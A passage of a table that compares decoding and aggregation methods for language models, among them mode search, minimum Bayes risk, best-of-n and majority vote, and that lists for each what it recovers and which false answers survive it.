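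| Mode search | Recovers the most probable string, and abstains if that string is a refusal | Any false answer that is the mode |
| Minimum Bayes risk | Recovers what most samples have in common and removes isolated inventions, but tends to reject rare abstentions | False claims that many samples share, and guesses that resemble one another |
| Sharpened answers | Recovers probable answers or refusals, as mode search does, with some variety | Probable false answers, which become more frequent |
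| Best-of-n | Recovers stored knowledge if the scorer reads the model, and adds outside information if the scorer has any | False answers that the scorer rates highly, and errors on questions where no sample is true |
| Majority vote | Recovers the most common answer, however the model words it | The most common answer, if it is false |
| Two-answer test | Adds abstentions and loses some true answers | False answers that the model repeats |
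| Vote on claims | Removes claims that few drafts support, including some true ones | Misconceptions that appear in most drafts |
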